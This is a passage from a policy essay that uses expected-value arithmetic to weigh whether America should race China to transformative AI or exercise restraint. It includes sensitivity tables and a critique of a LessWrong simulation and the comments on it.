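| b falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 1.11 | Hold back | Hold back |
| b rises to 0.9 | 0.37 | Race | Hold back |
| d falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 1.67 | Hold back | Hold back |
| d rises to 0.6 | 0.28 | Race | Hold back |
| r falls from 0.05 to 0.02 | 0.22 | Race | Race |
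| r rises to 0.10 | 1.11 | Hold back | Hold back |
| r falls to −0.02 | No minimum | Race | Race |
| China keeps a 4% chance of a decisive lead even if America races | 1.00 | Hold back | Hold back |

Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be almost as bad as catastrophe would race on the starting values, but would choose restraint if China were half as likely to take the lead or if restraint prevented twice as much danger. For someone who thinks it would be a quarter as bad as catastrophe, no single increase in a, b or d in the table justifies racing, but two together can. With a at 0.8 and d at 0.6, racing is justified if L exceeds 0.17 of C.

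The inputs tend to move together. Very rapid self-improvement by AI, for example, would raise both d and r. If it doubled them, L would still have to exceed 0.56 of C. Raising only d to account for an intelligence explosion would therefore overstate the case for racing.

A longer pause similarly increases both a and r. The policy's size matters less than how much safety it buys for each bit of lead it gives up. A light testing rule gives up very little. If a is 0.02 and r is 0.005, with b and d unchanged, the condition becomes:

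**L > 0.005 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 × 0.3) × C, or about 1.4 × C**

A decisive Chinese lead would have to be 1.4 times as bad as a catastrophe to justify rejecting this rule. The rule reduces the chance of catastrophe only a tenth as much as the pause did, but it is only one twenty-fifth as likely to open a gap. Some people think permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, so they could believe a Chinese lead would be that bad, but they would need to be confident that it would result in permanent tyranny.

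An opponent of the testing rule would do better to dispute r. If the rule lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, L would need to exceed just 0.28 of C to justify rejecting it. If the rule made nobody safer, r would be zero, and even a slight chance of handing China a decisive lead would be a reason to reject it. The dispute would then depend much more on whether the tests catch dangerous models than on the character of the Chinese government.

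### What if China is less careful?

If restraint puts less careful Chinese companies in front, r can be negative, as it was under some domestic rules in Gan's model. In that case, racing is better no matter how mild Chinese rule would be.

A simple calculation shows how much less careful China would have to be. Suppose that an American company in front has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it races and 10% if it slows down. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.6, restraint puts China in front 30% of the time. If only the country in front can cause the catastrophe, the total risk under restraint is:

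**0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × the Chinese risk**

If the Chinese risk is 27%, the total is about 15% and r is 0.05, as in the starting values. If the Chinese risk is 43%, the total is 20% and restraint makes no difference. At 50%, the total rises to 22%, r is −0.02, and racing is better even if L is zero.

In this example, China can be twice as dangerous as a racing American company, and four times as dangerous as a careful one, before restraint does more harm than good. That margin shrinks if restraint barely improves American safety. If slowing down lowered the American risk only from 20% to 18%, restraint would do more harm than good once the Chinese risk passed about 25%.

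*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* gives two reasons to expect a higher risk under a Chinese lead. Fewer people in China seem to work on keeping superintelligent AI under control. China's lead would also probably be narrow, so both countries would be racing recklessly. America might have a large enough lead to slow down at the crucial moment, but it would lose that advantage if it raced to the end.

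There are also reasons to think China might be more careful. If Beijing brought its AI projects under state control, its companies would no longer have to race one another. A party intent on keeping power might be quick to stop an AI that threatened its rule. But it would have to hear about the danger first, and officials in such a system may hide bad news, as the Soviet government did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Nobody has measured which of these effects is largest, so a confident claim that r is negative needs much better evidence than China's authoritarianism.

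### A simulation that favoured racing

A post on the forum LessWrong uses a simulation to try to answer the question. In the post, Abdullah wants a pause, and his friend Benjamin objects that China would win. Abdullah estimates the value of each possible future and finds, to his surprise, that racing scores higher than pausing.

The simulation gives extinction a value of 0. A future in which an international consortium safely builds transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, gets a value of 1. The other average values and risks are guesses:

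| Who builds transformative AI first | Chance of existential catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| America, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, after America drops out | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The program draws these quantities from probability distributions many thousands of times and averages the results. Racing has an average value of 0.754 and dropping out 0.722. If dropping out had a 10% chance of persuading China to join the consortium, its value would rise to 0.748, still just below racing, and with a 20% chance it would rise to 0.774, above racing. By interpolation, the two policies are equal at a chance of about 13%. The post describes 20% as the level needed, but it tested only 10% and 20%.

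The Chinese-led future after a race is worth 84% as much as the American-led one, so L is only about 0.16 of C. Racing still wins because dropping out brings no safety benefit to offset even that small loss. The published averages imply that America wins about 53% of the races, which makes the average chance of catastrophe in a race 14.7%, almost the same as the 15% risk from an unhurried China. If that 15% were 11%, dropping out would be slightly better than racing.

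America wins only 53% of the time in the simulation, which is odd given that China is set a year behind. This happens because the program draws the two countries' dates independently, even though both depend on the same technical discoveries. A commenter suggested instead setting China's lag behind America at one year, with a standard deviation of one year. America would then win about 84% of the time, and the value of racing would rise to about 0.82. The post's author linked the two dates and reported that the results hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

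Another commenter raised a deeper objection, that the post assumed its conclusion by treating success at controlling AI as mostly a matter of how hard the problem is. Races are dangerous because they reward developers who put less effort into safety, so a model in which effort matters little will make racing look harmless. The author replied that effort does matter in the simulation, since the consortium cuts the risk to 2%, and doubted that it should matter more.

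Another objection was that the simulation treats China's behaviour as fixed, when each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The author regretted leaving this out but did not know how to quantify it. An advocate of an international project added that America can keep developing AI while it negotiates, and that China would have less reason to agree if it knew America would hold back regardless.

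One commenter thought the many guesses gave a false impression of precision. That is a fair criticism of the third decimal place, and the lead of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in almost any of the inputs. But people who refuse to write down numbers still have to guess when they decide, and their guesses are harder to criticise. The post at least shows that the answer depends on four percentage points of Chinese risk.

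The most practical objection was that a country well ahead should use its lead to reduce the danger instead of racing. The author agreed that the answer could reverse if transformative AI were closer and the American lead longer. The simulation's median date for transformative AI was about 2037. Kokotajlo now expects AI research to be fully automated by the end of 2028, so the first change has probably happened. But the American lead is about eight months, somewhat less than the year assumed in the simulation.
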